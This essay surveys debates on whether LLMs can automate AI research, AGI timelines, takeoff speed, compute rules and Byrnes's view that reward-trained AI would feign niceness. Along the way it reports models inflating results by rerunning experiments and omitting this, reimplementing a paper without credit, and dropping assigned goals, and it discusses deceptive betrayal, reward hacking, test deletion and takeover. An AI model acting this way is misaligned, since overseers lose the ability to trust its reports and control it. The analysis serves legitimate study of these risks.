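Byrnes expects LLMs to help AI researchers as earlier software did. Code libraries and search engines have made research much faster, but nobody expects a search engine to invent a learning algorithm. If the missing method depends on concepts that LLMs can't form, running more copies won't help. A million Grogs with a database but no chance to study would get no closer to designing a cheaper laser scanner than a single Grog would.

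Dwarkesh Patel made a different objection in December 2025, before he changed his mind about how soon AGI would arrive. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would work out how to make machines learn as people do, a problem people have been trying to solve for most of a century. He compared the plan to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume. He also pointed out that companies were paying to train models in specific office skills, like making slides, and argued that they wouldn't need to do this if they were about to have an AI that could pick up such skills by itself.

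An inventor doesn't need the ability their invention provides. The people who built AlphaGo couldn't have beaten Lee Sedol at Go, and evolution produced the human brain without being able to think. So Patel's objection can't show that the plan is impossible.

The argument is stronger as a point about how research works. Someone who spends a year on a hard problem gets better at it, because each failed experiment changes how they think about the next one. An LLM agent has only its notes and whatever fits in its context. If finding the missing method takes a year of that kind of learning, agents may be stuck, because the ability to learn that way is what they are looking for. They could still find it without learning much along the way if it takes a large number of separate clever attempts instead.

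### Tests in which the goal is a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn define "research taste" as skill at picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and their test covers the last two. It has eight tasks, including choosing data for pretraining and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports the results, so that differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison.

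Each run could use one graphics chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard for the models to match.

The main result is a "compute multiplier". If the expert's run takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the average of a model's runs with the best human attempt, which if anything favours the humans.

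The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of compute used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Over a year, those rates would multiply efficiency by 16 and final scores by less than 1.8. Models' efficiency at reaching a good result is improving much faster than their ability to go beyond it. A ceiling on scores probably doesn't explain the difference, since Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to leave plenty of room above the experts' scores.

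Better models also help people work faster towards a clear goal. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was only a pilot, and progress on the task was easy to measure.

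Real work at an AI company is more varied. OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimated its agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks, also covers longer ones. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours in October, up from 13% in March. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not reflect ability alone. The agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

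OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. But researchers might also give up a lot to keep the internet, so what they use the agents for is more relevant. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work OpenAI's researchers handed to agents. People also had to help with over half of the longer tasks that agents completed. People were still deciding where the research should go, at least in September.

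### Tests that ask for a new method

Epoch AI tested invention more directly by asking models to reinvent something people had recently discovered. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to find a new way to train LLMs after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their results with a published method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of GPU time.

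SDPO gives a model more detailed feedback on its mistakes than ordinary reinforcement learning does. Suppose a model tries to repair the voucher shop's code and fails. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the only feedback is that the attempt failed. In SDPO, the model processes its attempt again alongside the error message that 29 February 2029 doesn't exist. With that information, it gives a lower probability to the faulty line, which adds one to the year. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model would give the line a low probability even without the error message.

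This is a useful improvement, but nothing like a new theory of learning. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying earlier methods. Owen's full report (2026) puts the figure for Fable 5 at only 2%.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If luck moves a score up or down by about one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out.

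This weakens the hope that a huge number of attempts will make up for a low success rate. Suppose agents propose 1,000 methods, one of them is a real advance, and their write-ups make a tenth of the failures look like successes. Someone then has to find the real advance among about 100 false ones. Agents could check the results, but only if they were more honest about other agents' work than these two were about their own.

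The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. So coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty, because models with access to it still couldn't fully implement it.

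The models may deserve a less harsh judgment, because Epoch AI compared them with a successful paper, and many human teams that look for a better training method don't find one. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same goal and budget. The comparison also covers only one method in one area, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

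In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different design. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute for each question, and the researchers who wrote each paper graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both results. In their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues say the agents dropped their ambitious targets on the first day and ignored some instructions.

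Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge an answer harshly because it differs from their own. Still, that bias wouldn't explain giving up on the first day. That looks more like what Fable 5.1 did when it abandoned a working method because the early experiments went badly.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

An AI can choose experiments more efficiently than experts and still fail to invent a method, because many inventions show no benefit until several parts are in place.

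Suppose there are 30 possible changes to a training method and each experiment takes five hours, so 3,000 hours are enough for 600 experiments. If each good change helps by itself, 30 experiments will find them all, and a researcher who guesses well will need fewer. Now suppose the breakthrough consists of four changes that help only when made together. There are 27,405 ways to choose four changes from 30, so blind search would have about a 2% chance of finding the right set in 600 experiments. A researcher 2.3 times as efficient would have about a 5% chance.

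Someone who understands why training fails may see that the four changes belong together and try that set first, rather than search blindly. Such insight can save thousands of experiments, but it helps little on a task where each small change produces a visible gain. TasteVal's tasks are deliberately easy to check and give quick feedback, so success on them probably depends more on efficient choices than on insight.

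Records of past improvements suggest a similar difference. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones, drawing on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One deep improvement was Muon, a new rule people invented for adjusting a network's parameters, which cut training time by 21%. The post also describes an AI system that rewrote a small program used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting the shapes of proteins, and made it over 15% better than the best human version. Experts said the system's strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

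Models also seem worse than people at judging which projects deserve attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about an unusual idea.

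The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence that AI systems can find a missing breakthrough, since Claude's chain of theta lifts was a deep idea. But Claude had human guidance and a proof checker to confirm each step, whereas a machine learning experiment takes hours and gives a noisy result. AI may therefore find deep ideas in mathematics well before it finds them in machine learning, unless someone can turn the search for a better learning method into a mathematical problem.

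Computing power would be less of an obstacle if Byrnes is right about the brain. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, 3,000 hours of chip time would provide about 10²² operations, half of what he thinks it would take to train a brain-like AGI. Agents with a few times Epoch AI's computing budget could then build one as soon as they had the right idea. His reassurance that LLMs won't build one therefore depends almost entirely on their being unable to come up with that idea.

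### Results that would favour each side

Further efficiency gains like the recent ones would do little to settle the dispute. Byrnes can accept that LLMs will become excellent tools, so his view is consistent with TasteVal's multiplier continuing to double or OpenAI's agents completing most eight-hour tasks.

If agents matched human inventions they had never seen, and did so across many papers without exaggerating their results, that would be strong evidence against his view. The strongest evidence would be a new learning method that agents found without a person suggesting the direction, and that let a model do something LLMs can't do now, such as learn linear algebra from a textbook and then extend it.

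Byrnes and Patel's objections would look much stronger if the next few generations of models became far more efficient but still achieved only about 15% of the gain from methods like SDPO. They would also look stronger if companies spent years running agents on the problem and people still found the missing method first.

These tests are hard to repeat because a published paper soon ends up in the training data, as SDPO apparently did. Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries. The discoveries also need to vary in importance, because reinventing a modest improvement doesn't show that a model could invent something as important as the transformer.

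People and AI working together may also find the missing breakthrough, in which case both sides could claim to have been right. Forecasts would then depend on which parts of the work AI speeds up. Suppose people alone would need 20 years to find the method, spending half of that time on ideas and half on experiments. The search would take 11 years if AI made only the experiments ten times faster, and two years if it made the work on ideas ten times faster as well.

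## How much time and warning each view leaves

Many people who doubt that LLMs will become AGI find the thought reassuring. They reason that AGI must be far off if it needs an invention nobody has made. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* commented that without LLMs there was no compelling reason to expect a better method within five or ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. The reader called this "a big sigh of relief". Another reader concluded that LLMs had given them a false sense of safety.

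Both reactions make sense, because AGI could be twenty years away and still arrive with almost no warning. The relieved reader was thinking about when AGI will arrive, and the alarmed one about how different it could be from the AI people are used to.

### A breakthrough as big as the transformer

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, it does not follow that AGI is far off. He assumes for the sake of argument that LLMs will never be AGI, and asks how much would have to change. He compares AI methods to species with common ancestors. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. Critics like LeCun usually say that the field went wrong with the transformer, so the missing advance may be no bigger than the transformer was.

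His estimate of the wait uses Lindy's law, which, as shown earlier, gives a 25% chance of another advance that big within three years. The rule follows from one assumption about timing. Let *a* be the time since the last breakthrough and *T* the time until the next. If today is a random moment in the gap between them, the fraction of the gap that has already passed, *a*/(*a* + *T*), is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait exceeds *t* years exactly when that fraction is below *a*/(*a* + *t*), so

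P(*T* > *t*) = *a*/(*a* + *t*)

The probability is one half when *t* = *a*, so the median wait for an advance as big as the transformer is nine years. The formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81, which somewhat supports people who expect a long delay.

The rule works on average for any gap that has ended, because a random moment has a 25% chance of falling in the gap's last quarter. Individual predictions can still be far off. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and models that reason at length in 2024. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have expected the next landmark in nine years, but deep learning took 34. Someone applying it in 2016 would have expected a six-year wait, but the transformer arrived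 a year later.

The wait depends heavily on which past advance is used as the landmark. The median is two years for an advance as important as reasoning models, 16 for one as important as deep learning and 59 for one as important as the multi-layer perceptron. Alexander's short estimates therefore depend on his critics being right that the field went wrong only recently.

A different assumption gives almost the same answer for the next few years. If major advances come at random, on average once every ten years (roughly how often the more fundamental ones have come by 80,000 Hours' count), the time since the last one doesn't matter. The chance of another within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), or 26% for three years. But the chance of waiting more than 27 years falls from 25% to 7%, so Alexander's figure for the near future depends less on the choice of assumption than the formula's long tail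 does. If AGI needs two such advances, as Hassabis thinks possible, the chance of getting both within three years is about 4%.

Later breakthroughs may also be harder to find than earlier ones. Alexander replies that growing fields attract more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant, and that the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. He also doesn't expect a long delay between having a new idea and using it fully. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large data centres now exist. This argument is convincing for a method that runs well on today's chips, but less so for one that copies the brain's sparse activity, which graphics cards handle badly.

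Alexander goes further and suggests extrapolating LLM progress even if LLMs fail. As long as LLMs keep improving with scale, companies have little reason to risk trying anything else. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, then progress at the same rate as before. This is roughly what happened with reasoning models in 2024. But the 43-year gap on his own list suggests that the right proposal isn't always available when it's needed.

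One commenter gave the relieved reader a separate reason to expect AGI fairly soon. In 2025 it cost roughly $200,000 to do as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. The commenter expected this to fall to about $30,000 in five years, which would let researchers try many more ideas at that scale, but put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if LLM progress stalled. The reader replied that the two might not disagree after all. A 20% chance may be a relief to someone who had expected AGI in three years, though it is still far too high to ignore.

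### From obscure to superintelligent within two years

Byrnes doesn't expect AGI especially soon. In 2025 he guessed that it was probably 5 to 25 years away, but added that nobody knows. He worries more about takeoff, the transition from AI of modest importance to superintelligence.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes measures takeoff from when the new kind of AI first does something impressive, such as helping with safety research or opening up a large new market. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He says the same gap takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*.

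In both scenarios, takeoff takes months rather than decades. In *AI 2027*, improving AI is hard and gets harder, but the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Byrnes thinks once someone has the right method, improving it will be easy, so takeoff could be sharp even if AI does none of the research.

His main reason is that the new method won't get its abilities by imitating people. LLMs became useful early because they learned from human text. Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go from scratch by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took little more.

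Developers could then improve a human-level system in obvious ways, by making it bigger, running it faster, copying it and combining what the copies had learned. Byrnes can't think of a bottleneck that would let the system do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he argues that anyone who expects a slow takeoff has to name one.

He expects all this to take two years at most. In the fastest case, a single training run could produce both the first impressive system and the first superintelligence, perhaps in the same week. He thinks a developer with a long lead and excellent secrecy could add months, but not years, by deliberately slowing down.

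Byrnes thinks the public probably wouldn't get to use the system before it became superintelligent. Its developers would need little money for chips, so they would be under little pressure to sell an early version, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. He compares the method's status just before takeoff to that of probabilistic programming (a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty), which today has some niche uses and enthusiastic supporters but which most people ignore.

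Byrnes also expects little warning from the economy. In the gradual scenarios associated with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now, so everyone would notice. Byrnes instead expects superintelligence to appear in a world much like today's, with better LLMs that people take for granted. He concludes that researchers need to develop safety methods and test procedures while the new kind of AI still seems irrelevant.

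### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff

Greenblatt replied in the comments that a bad version of the new method will come before a good one. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, though it would beat them at some tasks before then. Developers would probably combine it with LLMs, so it would add to existing trends rather than break from them. Greenblatt expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

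The history of Go provides evidence for both views. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to slightly better than the best. But Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range, and some got quite close to the top using imitation and human rules of thumb.

Greenblatt estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from skilled (two standard deviations above the median, or better than about 98% of players) to strongly superhuman (7.5 standard deviations above). In practice, he expects AI that is matching top humans to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

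Whether this slows takeoff depends on how much computation it takes to train the first human-level system. If training took ten chips and two weeks, as Byrnes expects, 40,000 times as much would be 400,000 chips for two weeks, which the largest data centres could provide. If it instead took the equivalent of 1,000 lifetimes of brain activity, that would be 10²⁷ operations on the common estimate, not far below the largest training runs of 2026. Another factor of 40,000 would then take more than four years, even with effective compute growing tenfold a year. Much of the disagreement about takeoff therefore comes from disagreement about how much computation the brain's method needs.

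Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it first appeared, and incomplete copies should be useful too. The reply was that engineers might copy the parts in a different order. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working engines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that worked until they added the last piece.

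Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make someone very rich. His examples of such breakthroughs include Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat, neither of which suggests a takeoff in two years. The most relevant is the nuclear chain reaction, which he includes with some hesitation. Six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission and the first atomic bomb, and building the bomb required enormous factories.

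But gradual progress can also be fast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By "superhuman" they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes moving in three months from expecting superintelligence to take "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030.

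People who expect LLM progress to continue therefore often expect less time than Byrnes does, but more warning. For example, METR spent three months inside Anthropic measuring how fast the company's research was accelerating, and published the result. If AGI instead came from an obscure group with ten chips, an outside evaluator would have had little reason to visit.

### Decades of adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as the Industrial Revolution, but they call it a "normal technology". In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products, which they call innovation, and from the adoption of those products by people and organisations, which they call diffusion. Electric motors,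 for example, transformed factories only after owners had spent decades redesigning their buildings and work around them.

This view can hold even if LLMs succeed. If a laboratory built an excellent AI doctor tomorrow, hospitals would still have to test it, change how their staff work and decide who was responsible for its mistakes. In September 2026 Narayanan gave programming as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that is essential but too hard to specify as a task.

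In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said the framework applies "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Byrnes's scenario and *AI 2027* both describe discontinuities, so the framework gives little evidence against either. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against an AI that doesn't need customers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar point about criminals, who can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

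Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also expects a slower transition, but his estimate has shortened. In April 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu discussed with Patel why AGI might be three decades away. In November 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gave Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040, about 14 years away.

Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* disagree mainly over whether better software alone can cause an explosion in AI's abilities. In this scenario, AI finds more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of chips, then uses those gains to find more. Erdil thinks there is a 10–20% chance of this over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that the difference isn't huge and that the world needs a serious plan in either case. Erdil still expects AI to keep improving, and thinks that next year it will be able to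 beat any game on the video game store Steam.

### Rules for large data centres

Large data centres are expensive and hard to hide, which makes them an obvious target for regulation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the earlier extrapolation, the largest training runs of 2026 use about 400 times that many. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would use one five-hundredth of the threshold. Even a full human lifetime of brain activity, on the common estimate, would amount to only a tenth of it.

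If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was public. He thinks that knowing where all the big data centres are and what they are running would then help governments only a little. He doesn't expect governments to control the earlier research either, because it consists of people experimenting with small models and publishing papers and code. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs help the researchers trying to replace them, who can say that they don't like LLMs either.

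Rules based on computing power would work better in Greenblatt's scenario, because the first dangerous version would need a large cluster. Governments would have perhaps a year or more to act before small groups could copy it. The rules would also work if LLMs scale to AGI, but better algorithms would gradually weaken them. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over four years.

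Kapoor and Narayanan criticise such rules for similar reasons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Nuclear controls are at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no physical equivalent and that rivals can match the leading models within months. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undermine the whole system.

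They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whoever causes it. For example, governments could help hospitals and power grid operators find security flaws, and could improve the screening of synthetic biology orders. Resilience is useful under every view, and unlike a rule about data centres, it keeps working when training gets cheaper. But Byrnes doubts it would be enough, because a superintelligence could exploit weaknesses that people and weaker AI systems had missed.

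Narayanan also suggests regulating AI research that runs in a closed loop without people, which he considers a better target than the amount of compute. This would address the route in *AI 2027* but do much less in Byrnes's scenario, where a few people could make the final improvements themselves.

| View | Time | Warning | Rules for large data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs automate AI research (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Measurable acceleration at a few companies, but little time to respond | Useful, though better algorithms weaken them |
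| AGI needs another breakthrough (Alexander) | Median of nine years for one as big as the transformer | Possibly a pause in LLM progress that people mistake for safety | Useful if the new method also needs large data centres |
| Brain-like AGI, sudden (Byrnes) | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 | Two years at most, perhaps none | Of little use |
| New method, gradual (Greenblatt) | About 20% within ten years if LLMs stall, according to one commenter | More than a year of weaker, costlier versions | Useful while the method is expensive |
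| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Decades for the full effects | Plenty, unless there is a discontinuity | Fragile, so resilience matters more |

### What the LEAP panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much the speed of progress changes estimates of risk. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its LEAP panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Panellists answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

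| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the experts' median answers. Otherwise optimistic panellists agreed with pessimists that faster progress raises the risk because it gives policy and society less time to adapt.

A rough calculation suggests that learning progress will be slow should cut someone's estimate of the risk to about a third. *Introducing LEAP* reports an older survey of the panel, in which the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, moderate progress 49% and slow progress 28%. If the risk by 2100 in the moderate scenario were 6%, halfway between the other two, the overall risk would also be about 6%. Learning that progress would be slow would lower it to 2%. The calculation is rough because medians don't combine exactly and the weights date from 2025. But a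 threefold cut is small next to the gap between the worried and sceptical forecasters of 2023, whose estimates of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160.

The slow scenario also combines two very different futures. In one, AI is still improving slowly in 2040. In the other, LLMs plateau before 2030 and someone discovers Byrnes's algorithm in 2035. Both count as slow progress up to 2030, so the 2% is an average over people who would be reassured by a plateau and people who would still be worried.

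Forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Together these imply about a 31% chance of one by 2035. Forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Such an event could prompt useful rules for LLMs, but it might teach governments nothing about a different kind of AI that hardly anyone was using.

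Governments may act before a disaster. The median expert surveyed gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both systems.

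The panel may also be underestimating how soon the rapid scenario could arrive. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. These errors concern what AI can do, so they don't show that the panel's 2% and 10% are too low, but they do suggest giving the 10% more weight than the panel's 2025 forecasts would.

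## Whether the good behaviour of current models says anything about later ones

The route to AGI affects how much time people have to prepare, and it may also determine what AGI tries to do. A system that learns by imitating people could pick up some of their decency along with their skills, whereas one that learns everything from rewards would have no source of decency unless its developers built one in.

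Many people find it encouraging that current LLMs are mostly polite and helpful. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that this is a good sign about current LLMs, but he thinks it is almost no evidence about the AI he expects to replace them. He considers it bizarrely optimistic to put the chance of doom at 50% or less.

### Imitating people and pursuing goals

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), Byrnes asks how an AI manages to do anything impressive, since random outputs almost never add up to a correct proof or a successful company. He argues that only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI does what a skilled person would do in a similar situation. The other is consequentialism, in which the AI has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them.

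Pretraining produces imitation directly. If the next word in a document is "sorry", training makes the network more likely to write "sorry" in that place. Byrnes says nothing like this happens in people. A person listening to a friend learns to predict what the friend will say, but to speak she has to send commands to her own mouth, and she copies the friend only if she wants to. Whether a teenager takes up skateboarding, for example, may depend on whether she admires or despises someone who does it.

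Byrnes imagines watching a man called Ahmed stand in a queue. An observer with no social instincts learns that the queue leads to ice cream, and joins it if she wants some. She may fully understand what Ahmed wants, but this gives her no reason to care whether he gets it. Most people also have social instincts, so they may feel sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad. Byrnes traces all human desires back to innate rewards, but he thinks an AI that learned only from rewards would be like the observer without social instincts, treating people like any other complicated mechanism, as something to use or work around.

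Such an AI could still be pleasant most of the time. If cooperating served its goals in 95% of situations, it would cooperate in those and betray people in the other 5%. Byrnes thinks many researchers expect the cooperation to spread to the remaining 5% because they are used to people, who usually care about fitting in.

Rewarding good behaviour might not solve this. An AI rewarded when people are happy might drug them. A penalty for lying applies only when someone catches the lie, so it may teach the AI not to get caught. Older reinforcement learning programs often exploited the exact wording of their rewards. For example, one paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

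### A proof measured in bits

According to Byrnes, the explanation for a current LLM's competent behaviour is 99% that people would do the same in similar circumstances, and 1% the training that comes after pretraining. He supports this with a partly made-up example, in which a model's chance of writing a correct answer to a difficult proof question rises at each stage of training. The gain at each stage can be expressed in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance:

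bits = log₂(chance after ÷ chance before)

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After RL on human or AI preferences | 1% | 3 |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 30% | 5 |

Pretraining provides about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%, which is less than the 99% Byrnes claims. But his starting figure greatly overstates the untrained model's chances. If a model picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a particular sequence of ten tokens. For a particular proof of 300 tokens, the chance would be 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, and pretraining's share would rise to 99.8%.

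The share therefore depends heavily on the length of the answer, so it is a poor measure of motives. Most of the bits come from learning to write mathematics instead of gibberish, and writing a fake proof requires nearly all of the same bits.

Suppose an agent must get the voucher shop's code to pass its tests. It could repair the expiry date or delete the failing test. Either way, it has to know the programming language, find the right file and understand what the test checks. The choice between the two takes very few bits to specify, but it is much better evidence than those skills of whether the agent should be trusted. Later training that raised the agent's chance of deleting the test from 5% to 95% would take 4.2 bits, fewer than RL with verifiable rewards adds in Byrnes's example.

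Byrnes also argues that later training changes a model's weights much less than pretraining does. When developers train on preferences, they often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained version. He thinks training with verifiable rewards uses most of its computation to generate attempts and makes relatively few updates to the weights.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the view that reinforcement learning (RL) changes a model only a little. Cai, Cao and colleagues found that the rank-1 part of the change to each weight matrix (one column multiplied by one row) was enough to recover over 99% of the improvement in reasoning from RL. But if such a small change can greatly improve a model's reasoning, an equally small one might change its motives.

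Byrnes's stronger point is that later training mostly selects from patterns of behaviour the model learned from text. This is a good reason to expect human-like behaviour, though not necessarily good behaviour, because human text contains plenty of liars and stories about AI systems that turn on their makers.

Pretraining may also account for less of a model's ability as models take on harder problems. If a pretrained model would solve a problem once in a billion attempts, raising its chance to 50% would take 29 bits of later training. Byrnes accepts that his rule of thumb could stop being true if companies scale up RL enough, and says people should worry more about deception in that case.

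### Why Byrnes thinks current models are mostly benign

Byrnes uses three pie charts without numbers to show how training affects a model's behaviour. The numbers below are invented but follow the same pattern.

| Behaviour | After pretraining | After RL on preferences | After RL with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, and stays nice | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Nice until betrayal would pay | 3% | 4.5% | 25% |
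| Incoherent, rude or otherwise unwanted | 37% | 5.5% | 5% |

In human text, people who seem nice usually don't turn out to be plotting against everyone, so genuine niceness starts with a large lead over feigned niceness, in this example 20 to 1. Training on preferences removes most of the rude and incoherent behaviour, but the ratio stays at 20 to 1 because genuine and feigned niceness look the same to the person comparing outputs. Training on verifiable rewards then favours whatever succeeds, including cheating, and the ratio falls below 3 to 1.

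Byrnes's evidence for the last change was fairly thin in 2025, consisting partly of his general argument about rewards and partly of reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. Some early training environments had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and developers can fix those. He thinks each gain in competence may still bring some loss of trustworthiness, and he doesn't know whether developers can eliminate that loss.

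This puts him closer to most safety researchers than his forecast suggests. He finds it implausible that the Claude models that predate training with verifiable rewards were scheming. But a brain-like AGI would never imitate internet text, so it wouldn't start with any of the behaviour in the table's top row.

### Teaching a model better reasons

Optimists can reply that observed behaviour is better evidence than a theory about a machine nobody has built. Byrnes says he can understand the optimists by picturing a Claude that keeps getting smarter and loses its remaining oddities until it is AGI. In that scenario, developers could simply instruct it to act in people's long-term interest.

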